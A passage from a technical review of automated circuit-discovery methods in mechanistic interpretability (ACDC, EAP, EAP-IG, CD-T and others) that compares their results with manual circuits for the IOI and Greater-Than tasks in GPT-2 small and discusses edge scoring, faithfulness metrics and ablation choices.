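3. MLP 7 processes it at "is".
4. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" from the end of the prompt and help to produce the pronoun. MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the output.

MLP 7 at "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. This count somewhat favours MLPs, because the graph splits each head's connections among its query, key and value but assigns all of an MLP's connections to one node. The later checks are better evidence. Mathwin and colleagues confirmed that the heads attend to these positions in the unaltered model, and path patching supported the importance of the route through "is". Few people would guess that a model stores someone's gender at the word "is",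 so the automated search led researchers to a computation they might not have looked for.

### Six algorithms on the IOI task

The most striking disagreement over MLPs appears in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026). The paper introduced CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, and used it to run six algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. These were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and three newer methods. EAP-GP averages the gradient along a path adapted to the model, IBCircuit learns a mask, and contextual decomposition (CD-T) follows each component's contribution forward through the network.

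They compared each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the manual circuit. They also ran two faithfulness tests, scaled so that 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is its logit difference on corrupted prompts. The first test replaces all activations outside the circuit with their values from a corrupted prompt, and the second sets them to zero.

| Algorithm | Faithfulness with corrupted values | Faithfulness with zeros | Reference heads found |
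|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

The three EAP methods recovered 60% to 67% of the reference heads. ACDC did badly, but Seth and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, which forced its variable number of edges into a fixed number of components. CD-T's 15 components were all 12 of the model's MLP layers and three heads outside the reference set.

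MLPs cannot move information between positions, so any circuit that solves the task must include attention heads that carry information about the names to the end of the sentence. CD-T therefore can't have found a second mechanism run by MLPs alone.

The faithfulness scores don't describe the top 15 components either. In their experiment on a Llama model, Seth and colleagues kept 70% of the components, which would be about 109 of 156 in GPT-2 small. A CD-T circuit of that size with all 12 MLPs would also contain 97 of the 144 heads, quite possibly including many of the reference heads. A sample run elsewhere in the paper lists a circuit of 46 components, three times as many as in the overlap test. Large circuits are also easier to make faithful. EAP-IG's circuit had only 2.1 times the logit difference of random circuits of the same size.

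CD-T's perfect score under zero ablation may come from the MLPs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) explains that the form of ablation determines which task a circuit has to perform. If everything outside the circuit is set to its average value on IOI prompts, the circuit only has to choose the right name, but if everything outside is set to zero, the circuit must also supply whatever the model needs to predict a name at all. A circuit that includes all 12 MLPs never runs with one set to zero, whereas the circuits found by the other methods may have left some out.

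Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should compare mechanisms by measuring faithfulness, not overlap. CD-T's result supports the advice against using overlap, since its lack of overlap is poor evidence of a different mechanism. But when a circuit contains most of the model, a high faithfulness score is equally poor evidence that the top-ranked components are the important ones. Seth and colleagues separately tested a larger Llama model by removing the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest. With CD-T's ranking, the model kept 50.2% of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions, slightly less than the 51.9% it kept with a random ranking. This test covered only one model and one task, and CD-T relies on approximations for Llama that GPT-2 doesn't need.

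### The 15 reference heads

The reference set itself omits some heads from the manual circuit. Seth and colleagues name six classes that its 15 heads come from, which don't include the Negative Name Mover Heads. They don't list the heads individually, but the set appears to exclude 10.7 and 11.10. The six classes contain 24 heads in the manual circuit, so the set also excludes at least nine others.

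Under this reference, 10.7 and 11.10 count as errors even when an algorithm correctly ranks them among its top components. Each EAP method also included MLP 0, which counts as another error despite evidence that the model needs that layer. For EAP and EAP-IG, this leaves five heads outside the reference set. If two of these are 10.7 and 11.10, each method placed at least 11 heads from the full manual circuit in its top 15, not nine. CD-T's three heads could also include 10.7 and 11.10, so some may belong to the manual circuit even though none are in the reference set.

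### How contextual decomposition works

Hsu and colleagues, who developed CD-T, got very different results from it. Their method splits every activation into a relevant part β, which comes from the component under study, and a remainder γ. For an attention head, β starts as the difference between the head's output on an IOI prompt and its average output on three-name prompts, and γ starts as that average. The method then passes both parts through the rest of the model. A linear step with weights W and a constant b gives

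β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

and γ′ follows the same rule with the two parts exchanged. Suppose that β = 2, γ = 3, W = 2 and b = 1. Then Wβ = 4 and Wγ = 6, so β′ receives 40% of the constant and becomes 4.4, while γ′ becomes 6.6. Their sum is 11, exactly what the step would produce from the undivided input of 5.

When the target is the model's output, the score is the task measure calculated from the relevant part alone. When the target is inside the model, the score is the size of β divided by the size of γ. Hsu and colleagues note that this ratio does not account for direction, so the method can find components that work against the correct answer.

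To illustrate the method on the IOI task, they partly followed the manual analysis, which told them which token positions to look at:

| Target | Main heads found | Difference from the manual account |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | Five backup heads not listed |
| Name Mover Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 not listed |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 3.0, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 5.10 | 5.10 added, 6.9 missing |
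| Induction Heads | 3.0, 4.11 | 2.2 scored high, but so did heads outside the manual circuit |

The first step alone found all three Name Mover Heads, both negative heads and three backup heads. Hsu and colleagues also ran CD-T as a fully automatic search, which recovered the manual circuits' heads across the IOI, Greater-Than and docstring tasks with an average area under the curve of 0.97. Their reference list for IOI contains head 11.0 where the manual circuit has 11.10. If this is more than a misprint, they penalised CD-T for correctly finding a negative head.

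### One method, two results

The contrast arises mainly because Hsu and colleagues allowed only attention heads as candidates. They did this to match earlier work and left MLPs for future research. CircuitKIT ranked heads and MLPs together, so MLPs could take places that heads would otherwise have filled.

The two versions may also differ in how much of a component's output they count as relevant. Subtracting the average over three-name prompts removes whatever a component outputs regardless of which name is repeated. Seth and colleagues say their version needs only ordinary prompts, but don't specify how it makes the initial split. If it counts a component's whole output as relevant, a layer can score high for output that is the same on every prompt. Hsu and colleagues also divided each score by the average for its layer, because scores from different layers tend to differ in size. The CircuitKIT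 paper mentions no such correction.

Finally, the hand-guided analysis examined one position at a time, while CircuitKIT gave each head or MLP a single score for the whole prompt. A head that matters only at the last word could stand out in the first analysis but not in the second. No one has changed these choices one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The restriction to heads is enough to explain why no MLPs appeared in the original results, but not why the three heads in CircuitKIT's top 15 fall outside the reference set.

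### Large units and missing computation

Ranking MLPs against heads compares units of very different sizes. In GPT-2 small, one MLP has 24 times as many weights as one head, and twice as many as all the heads in its layer combined. If a score adds up the sizes of many small effects, an MLP whose 3,072 neurons each contribute 0.001 would score about 3.1, while a head whose 64 output channels each contribute 0.02 would score about 1.3. The MLP would rank higher even though each of the head's channels has 20 times the effect of each neuron. CircuitKIT can score neurons individually, but Seth and colleagues tested this for IOI only on a Llama model.

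An MLP's inclusion in a circuit is more informative when the search could easily have left it out. MLP 7 in the pronoun circuit meets this standard, because ACDC selected it at one word and later experiments supported the route through that word. CD-T's twelve MLPs do not, because a ranking that puts every MLP near the top cannot show which of them contribute to the task. Their high ranking looks more like an artifact of the method than a discovery.

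For IOI, MLP 0 is the best-supported addition to the manual circuit. It was the only MLP that the EAP methods placed in their top 15, and the only one whose removal alone had a large effect in the manual study. The manual account also omits the later MLPs. The model fails without them, but researchers have yet to show which of these layers matter or what they compute. An automated circuit may therefore be right to include MLP 9, for example, but comparing it with the manual circuit can't show whether it is.

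## High-scoring edges with no role in the manual account

Automated searches also return edges that are missing from the manual account, often between two components of the manual circuit. Some of these edges rank high because the algorithm overestimated their effect. Many others were never tested by hand, so their absence from the manual account is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

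### What an edge score estimates

Measuring the effect of ablating each edge takes a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all these effects from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. As given earlier, the score of the edge from component u to component v is

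score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

The difference z′_u − z_u is how far ablation moves the edge's activation. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as v's input starts to move. Multiplying them gives the change in loss that ablation would cause if that rate stayed constant, so EAP is a linear estimate of the effect of ablating the edge.

The method is fast because v's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. A small change in any of these outputs changes the sum by the same amount, so a single gradient at v can be used for every edge into v.

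EAP's estimate goes wrong when the loss is not linear in the activation. Suppose the loss is f(x) = (x − 1)², where x is one activation, and ablation moves x from its clean value of 2 to a corrupted value of 0. The loss is 1 at both points, so ablating the edge has no effect. But the gradient at 2 is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 and the activation changes by −2, so EAP gives the edge a score of −4. A search that ranks edges by absolute score could easily include it.

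EAP-IG, the variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over m inputs between the corrupted and the original prompt:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and the corrupted prompt. In the example, the gradient rises evenly from −2 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2. It averages to zero over the whole path, and so the score is zero as well. With only a few steps the cancellation is incomplete, because the formula includes the original prompt but not the corrupted one:

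| Gradient used | Average gradient | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value only (EAP) | 2 | −4 |
| Five points (EAP-IG with m = 5) | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| The whole path | 0 | 0 |

Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with five steps, but their results from varying the number on three tasks suggested that three steps would have been enough. Averaging only the gradients on the original and corrupted prompts also worked surprisingly well. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than this baseline on only one of six tasks.

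### Overestimated edges in real models

Errors like the one in the example also occur in trained models. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the measured effects of ablating each edge in the four-layer docstring model. The scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and on average they made an edge look about twice as important as it was.

In the worst overestimates that Syed and colleagues examined, the edge came directly from the model's embeddings, and the effect of corrupting it levelled off between the clean and corrupted values. EAP overestimated the effect because it extrapolated the steep initial change. They suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, which would explain why edges between later components didn't show the same curve. A high EAP score on an edge from the embeddings therefore needs more checking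 than most.

Despite these errors, EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so a good match is apparently poor evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept improved the match on the docstring task, since ACDC measures the effects that EAP only estimates.

EAP-IG corrects only some of the errors. Across their six tasks, Hanna and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects, higher than EAP's, but its average error was not consistently smaller. Its top edges agreed with the measured ranking better than EAP's only up to about the top 50, so there is little reason to trust EAP-IG more than EAP on an edge ranked 400th.

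One remaining source of error is that EAP-IG gives every step along the path the same weight, even if the edge's activation moves a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that this can put edges in the wrong order even when their effects simply add up. A small invented case shows how. The input x moves from 0 to 1, edge A carries a = x² and adds a² to the output, and edge B carries b = x and adds 0.8b:

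| Edge | True change in output | EAP-IG over the whole path | CEAP over the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks B first although A matters more. Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the distance the activation moves in that step and ranks them correctly here. Their proof covers only additive effects, but components in a real model also interact in other ways.

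### Important edges with scores near zero

A gradient can also be close to zero at the original prompt even when ablating the edge would change the output a lot. This happens at the OR gates described earlier and inside attention heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AtP* for the node version of the method, which scores components instead of edges.

An attention head turns its matching scores into weights that add up to 1. Once one token has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights. If a head chooses between two tokens and one scores 8 higher than the other, that token's weight is 0.9997. If corruption makes it score 2 lower than the other instead, its weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate of this change is −0.003, because the gradient is almost zero at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues avoid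 the problem by recomputing the attention weights with the corrupted query or key, and using the gradient only for what comes after. In Pythia-12B, this accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention components.

Kramár and colleagues found that estimates can also go wrong when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and reduces the estimated total to 0.01. To prevent this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

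When a circuit has a fixed number of edges, scoring an important edge near zero lets in another edge that may do nothing. Omitting the important edge can also make other selected edges useless. On subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low. Many of the heads that EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so pruning removed them. Pruning left nothing of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges, and no EAP circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges had any faithfulness. EAP-IG gave the missing edge a high score and did not have this problem.

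Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradient scores only to decide which components to test first, then ablating the top candidates to measure their actual effects. This removes false high scores with little compute, since researchers usually care about a small number of components. It helps less with important components that scored low, so they also suggest ablating random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

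### Connections nobody tested

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, many high-scoring edges would have no role in the manual account, because the IOI researchers mostly tested connections by replacing what one head sends to a whole group of receivers, and tested the finished circuit by ablating heads.

That final test left far more connections active than the manual account describes. The 26 heads form 295 pairs in different layers, which makes 885 possible edges when each receiving head's queries, keys and values are counted separately. Restricting heads to particular token positions rules out some of these edges. Others stayed active, such as direct connections from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads, although in the manual account the Previous Token Heads act through the Induction Heads.

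An algorithm that tests edges one by one can be right to keep an edge that has no role in the manual account. The IOI researchers never removed that edge alone, so their study provides no evidence against it. An extra head is different, because they had at least included it in their search for direct effects on the output and on the main groups of heads.

Some edges without a role come from the way researchers derive edges from a selection of heads. In Conmy and colleagues' comparison, Subnetwork Probing and HISP selected components, and the researchers then added every edge between two selected components. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, an unimportant edge can connect two important components. Neither algorithm could leave such an edge out. The 1,041-edge reference for IOI can also include unimportant edges, because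 it links whole classes of heads.

Finding the right components also doesn't guarantee finding the right connections. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than, the later-year task, reached 51%.

### Testing the manual circuit by its edges

Cutting the connections that the manual IOI account leaves out changes the circuit's performance, so at least some of them have an effect. Miller and colleagues kept only the edges that the account describes, at the positions it specifies, and replaced everything else with averages from three-name prompts. The median result was close to 150% of the model's logit difference, compared with 87% in the original head-level test.

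A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favours the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Since both tests ablated the heads outside the circuit, the most likely explanation is that unlisted connections among the remaining components had been lowering the logit difference. An edge search that ranks by absolute score should find some of these connections, which would look like additions to the manual circuit.

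Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues later found that extreme scores for automated circuits mostly come from prompts on which the full model shows hardly any effect, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. That can't explain the high median, because a few extreme prompts barely affect it.

Alexandre Variengien, who worked on both the IOI and the Greater-Than circuits, applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It follows each complete path from the input to the output, and feeds every path outside the proposed explanation with activations from a different prompt. For these paths he used a prompt from the same template with other names. He ran two versions on 100 examples:

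| What the test preserved | Share of the model's logit difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads, with all MLPs on every path between them | 50% | 57 points |
| Only direct connections between the circuit's heads, with MLP 0 supplying the names to the Name Mover Heads | 22% | 64 points |

The second version was lenient in other ways, since it kept every path from the embeddings to several inputs of the earlier heads. The drop from 50% to 22% still suggests that much of what appears in the manual account as a connection between two heads passes through MLPs.

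Variengien concluded that the IOI circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and are hard to describe briefly. If so, an automated circuit with hundreds of unfamiliar edges may match the model more closely than the manual account does, yet still be of little use as an explanation.

Oddly, one strict test raised the score and the other lowered it. One test used averages as replacement values and the other used activations from single prompts. Variengien thought this difference explained part of the drop from 87%, so neither result measures the effect of the unlisted edges alone. But the original 87% clearly depended on leaving those edges in place.

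### The edges ACDC left out of Greater-Than

The disagreement is reversed on the Greater-Than task. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with a threshold of 0.01585 on the probability difference between later and earlier years. The run kept 68 of the 262 edges in the manual reference circuit, omitted the other 194, and kept no edges from outside it. A random selection of 68 edges from the whole graph would contain about half a reference edge on average, so the perfect precision is not due to chance.

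The omissions are harder to interpret, because the manual study did not claim 262 separate edges. In Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the main analysis works backwards from the output, as in the IOI study, but includes MLPs. The researchers replaced one component's contribution at a time with its value on a prompt whose starting year ends in "01". They measured the effect on the output, then on MLPs 11, 10, 9 and 8 in turn. The main text singles out 24 connections:

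| Connections | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs 8 to 11 → output | 4 | Large effects when patched one at a time |
| Among MLPs 8 to 11 | 6 | The later MLPs depend heavily on the earlier ones |
| Head 9.1 → MLP 9, and six earlier heads → MLP 8 | 7 | Clear effects when patched one at a time |
| The same seven heads → output | 7 | Strong for 9.1 and weaker for the others, which the researchers added together |

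When the original prompt could reach the model only through the circuit, GPT-2 small kept 89.5% of its performance. This result supports the connections as a set, but not each connection individually.

Conmy and colleagues started from a longer version of the circuit that runs back to the input tokens. They again linked whole groups, and included the query, key and value connections between heads. The manual account also had all earlier layers feeding the queries of the middle-layer heads. Those edges alone would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLPs.

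At least 170 of ACDC's 194 omissions are edges other than the 24 connections from the main analysis. The experiments behind the longer circuit may support some of these edges. Others are in the reference because of the linking rule or the compromise over queries, and omitting them contradicts no experimental result. ACDC recovered all five types of component in the manual account, so most of its omissions are probably parallel links between groups it had already connected.

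The omitted edges may still matter. When ACDC removed each one, the probability difference fell by less than 0.016 or improved, but small losses can add up. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien tested other circuits of similar size, performance improved with each additional component shared with their own circuit, as long as a path from the input to the output remained. A fair score for ACDC would count only edges tested individually and list the rest as unknown.

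### How many edges a circuit needs

The number of edges without a manual role also depends on how faithful the circuit has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a normally fine-tuned model with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. For each, it reports the first circuit size at which EAP-IG reached a given faithfulness:

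| Task and target | Normal model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, 90% | 4,000 edges | 1,000 edges |
| IOI, 95% | 16,000 edges | 2,000 edges |
| Greater-Than, 95% | 8,000 edges | 2,000 edges |

For the normal model, raising the target on IOI from 90% to 95% added up to 12,000 edges. No manual account could give each of them a role, and most presumably contribute very little. The number of unexplained edges depends partly on the target chosen for the search. It also depends on how the model was trained, since the adversarially trained model needed far fewer.

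### Edges that change with the sample

A search usually averages edge scores over a sample of prompts, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Nikankin and colleagues used a sign-stability filter to address edges whose scores change sign between samples. Wu and colleagues instead examined whether the search selects the same edges for different samples.

For each task, they generated about 10,000 prompts, drew four sets of 1,000, and searched for a circuit in each set. They compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. They did this for two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, and analysed each sentence template separately.

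CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's in these comparisons, and sometimes clearly more so, with similar faithfulness. Some edges therefore appear in only some EAP-IG circuits because of how the method scores them. If the prompts alone caused the variation, changing how the method weights the gradient would not reduce it.

An edge that appears in all four circuits is probably not there because of a few unusual prompts. Checking for this is especially useful for edges near the cutoff, but it doesn't rule out systematic errors, which also recur across circuits. In the example with f(x) = (x − 1)², EAP returns −4 however many samples a researcher draws. EAP could also consistently overestimate edges from the embeddings in this way.

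An edge can also recur without doing anything specific to the task. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for even largely unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap of 0.05 to 0.15 on the same index. They note that the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 is often crucial. That edge would recur across samples of IOI prompts, but finding it would not help explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

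Edges that are stable within one template may not appear in others. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb agreement templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. An edge could appear in every sample from one group and in none from the other.

Assigning a role to a recurring edge requires ablating it alone, identifying the information it carries, and checking that the receiving component uses that information. An edge that appears in only some samples can also pass these tests. If two edges carry the same signal and have nearly equal scores, small differences between samples may determine which one enters the circuit, even though the model uses both on every prompt.

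## Components that depend on prompts, positions and replacement values

A component can enter or leave an automated circuit even when the model hasn't changed. Which components the circuit includes depends on what the corrupted prompts keep from the original prompts, which sentence templates the researchers use, whether the search separates token positions, and what value replaces an ablated activation. ACDC's IOI runs differed from the manual study in their templates, treatment of token positions, and replacement values.

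### What the corrupted prompts keep the same

As docstring heads 0.2 and 0.4 suggest, ACDC can miss a component whose output is the same on the normal and corrupted prompts. This can happen with the three-name prompts for IOI because they keep the sentence structure. For example, a component that raises the scores of all names whenever a sentence ends in "gave a drink to" would have the same output on both prompts, so ACDC would drop it. ACDC could still detect a component that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" because they appear in the prompt, since it would raise other names on the corrupted prompt. If the extra heads 9.2 and 11.11 help to predict that a name comes next, they are therefore more likely to raise the names in the prompt than all names.

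A different corrupted prompt would hide different components. Researchers could keep the first two names and change only the third, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct answer is now "John". In GPT-2 small, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so everything before the third name is the same in both prompts. The Previous Token Heads 2.2 and 4.11 act just after the first "John", before the change. Cutting the edges that carry their output from that position would have no effect, and ACDC could drop two heads that the manual account needs.

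The copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used has the same property. Their normal and corrupted sequences differ only in the last five tokens, so ablation directly changes activations only at those positions. They point out that earlier tokens can still affect the answer through attention.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from two tiny transformers that Conmy and colleagues tested. A compiler built both from programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. One model reverses a list, for example turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. ACDC recovered this model's circuit perfectly at every positive threshold when it used zeros as replacement values, but it did worse than random guessing when it took those values from corrupted lists.

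A likely reason is that reversing a list requires information about positions, and a corrupted list with different numbers still has the same positions. The parts that handle position would therefore have the same output on both lists. Corrupted lists could reveal these parts only if the positions were randomised as well. Replacing an output with zero changes it unless it was already zero.

Conmy and colleagues found that all the methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. They suggest varying these prompts systematically to learn what each part of a circuit does. For example, if a head drops out of the circuit when the corrupted prompts keep the original names, it probably carries information about the names.

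### One task, several circuits

The choice of normal prompts also affects which edges ACDC keeps. Its IOI runs used one sentence template, while the manual study used 15, with both name orders. For example, ablating an edge might raise the KL divergence by 0.08 on prompts that name "John" first and have no effect on prompts that name "Mary" first. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would keep the edge if every prompt named "John" first, but would drop it in an even mixture, where the average increase is 0.04.

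In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used ACC++, which traces a separate circuit for each prompt, to study how much circuits vary within the task. They generated 100 prompts for each combination of 15 wordings and the two name orders, 3,000 in all, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly.

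Each connection in a circuit is listed together with the signals it carries. The distance between two circuits is the share of entries in their combined list that appear in only one of them. The table gives the average distance between circuits in the same group, scaled so that the average over all pairs of prompts is 1.

| Model | What mainly separates the circuits | Same name order | Same wording |
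|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Name order | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither clearly | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

Franco and colleagues conclude that none of these models has a single IOI circuit. Prompts form families with similar circuits, and the researchers propose describing each family by its most typical circuit.

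For GPT-2 small, the average distances show a weaker division than the clustering does. If the two name orders are about equally common in the data, circuits for prompts with the same order are about 6% closer together than circuits for prompts with different orders. Having the same wording makes a similar difference, about 7%. A small relative change in distance can still mean a larger relative change in overlap. For example, if the average distance were 0.80, two circuits would share about 22% of their combined list when the name order was the same and 18% when it was different.

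The families also became less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only heads and MLPs and ignored the signals between them. Much of the variation is therefore in how the components communicate, which a comparison by heads can't detect. For example, head 9.9 is in the typical circuit for both name orders, but the signals that direct its attention are very different in each. Induction Head 5.9, by contrast, receives almost the same signals in both.

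Franco and colleagues traced the difference in head 9.9 to how the model marks the correct name. When "John" comes first, several earlier heads mark "Mary" as the second name in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the sentence, which makes 9.9 attend to "Mary". When "Mary" comes first, the earlier heads mark it with more general signals about sentence structure. These descriptions are approximate, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test.

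The circuit for prompts that name "John" first includes heads 2.5, 3.8 and 5.0, which attend from the second name back to "and". None of these heads are in the manual circuit. The manual analysis may have missed them, partly because it averaged over both name orders, but ACC++ shows only that they influence where later heads attend.

### Whether different circuits do different work

Different circuits may still perform the same computation, as in the copying task. For that task, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on new data for each of four token-frequency bands and a control sample.

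Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. The researchers then started with the edges ACDC had found in all five conditions and added those it had found in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 in their own condition and by 0.733 in the others. The second gain is 97% of the first, a ratio called the transfer efficiency. A ratio near 100% means the edges are useful for any token frequency, and a ratio near zero means they are useful only in their own condition.

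A high ratio is informative only if the test can also give a low one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLPs.

| Experiment | Edge overlap, same condition | Edge overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
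|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Two rules, six small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The test can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for different frequency bands were also largely interchangeable.

This doesn't contradict the ACC++ results, because name order may change what the model has to do, while token frequency leaves the copying rule the same. But the evidence on IOI is incomplete, because Franco and colleagues compared the structure and signals of their circuits without testing whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another. If the circuit for "Mary first" prompts worked equally well on "John first" prompts, the families would probably be different ways of reaching the same result. The opposite signals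 entering head 9.9 make a real difference between families more plausible in IOI than in the copying task.

### What merging token positions hides

Because ACDC normally merges token positions, it has to keep or drop a head's work at all positions together. Head 1.4 in the docstring model, for example, copies information in both the function's definition and the docstring, and a graph with merged positions cannot include one job without the other. The outgoing edges give some help in telling the jobs apart, since the job in the definition should appear as an edge to head 2.0 and the job in the docstring as edges to the queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6. The incoming edges are harder to interpret because an edge from head 0.5 to head 1.4 could support either job or both.

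Merging also affects which edges score highly. *Edge attribution patching* and similar methods usually add up an edge's scores over all positions. In this invented example, three edges have scores at three positions:

| Edge | First name | Second "John" | Final "to" | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
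| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Edge A ranks last by the sum because its two large effects cancel out. B ranks above C, although B has only a small effect at any one position. Summing can therefore omit edges whose large effects cancel out and include edges that have only small effects at many positions.

Both problems occur in GPT-2 small. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) compared ways of ranking the edges for IOI. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different prompt samples with the same method changed only 3.9%. To test for the second problem, they replaced the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value, which changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

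Their solution gives every component a separate node at each position. This requires a new kind of edge, because attention heads move information between positions. To score such an edge, the method does the following:

1. It replaces one vector used by the head, which can be the query at the current position or the key or value at an earlier one, with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. It recalculates the head's output, including the attention weights.
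3. It multiplies the change in that output by the gradient of the task measure.

In symbols, with z_h as the head's normal output, z*_h as its recalculated output and M as the task measure:

score = (z*_h − z_h) · ∇M

The gradient is taken with respect to the head's output. The second step recalculates the attention weights exactly, which avoids the error that occurs when one token already has nearly all the attention.

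Separating positions makes the graph much larger. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the graph averages almost 600,000 edges, about 18 times the 32,923 in ACDC's finer graph. Separating positions also creates a problem when prompts differ in length, since the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solved this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, such as the first name, the second name and the phrase about the place. They add up the scores within each span, so scores can still partly cancel in longer spans.

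A schema requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore analysed the two IOI name orders separately, which also prevents differences between them from averaging out.

They tested the method on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Their stricter measure of faithfulness was how often the circuit predicted the same next token as the full model. Circuits that treated positions separately reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that didn't. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as human ones if that model's input also showed which tokens influenced the prediction most.

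Some of this reduction in size comes from how the researchers count edges. A circuit with merged positions has to include an edge at every position, even if the model uses it at only one. The smaller circuits are still more informative, because they show where in the sentence each edge matters. But the comparison covers only size and faithfulness, so it doesn't show how many of the extra or omitted heads in earlier circuits came from merging positions.

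### Zeros, averages and values from other prompts

The replacement value affects which components appear important. Suppose one component outputs 5 on every prompt, while another outputs 1 on the normal prompt and either 1 or −1, equally often, on corrupted prompts. Zero ablation changes the first component's output by 5 and the second's by 1. Mean ablation and resample ablation both leave the first unchanged. Mean ablation changes the second by 1, while resample ablation changes it by 0 or 2, depending on the corrupted prompt.

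Zero ablation favours components whose usual output the model relies on, even if that output is unrelated to the particular answer. Mean and resample ablation favour components that carry prompt-specific information. Resample ablation can also add misleading information, because the replacement may support a different answer.

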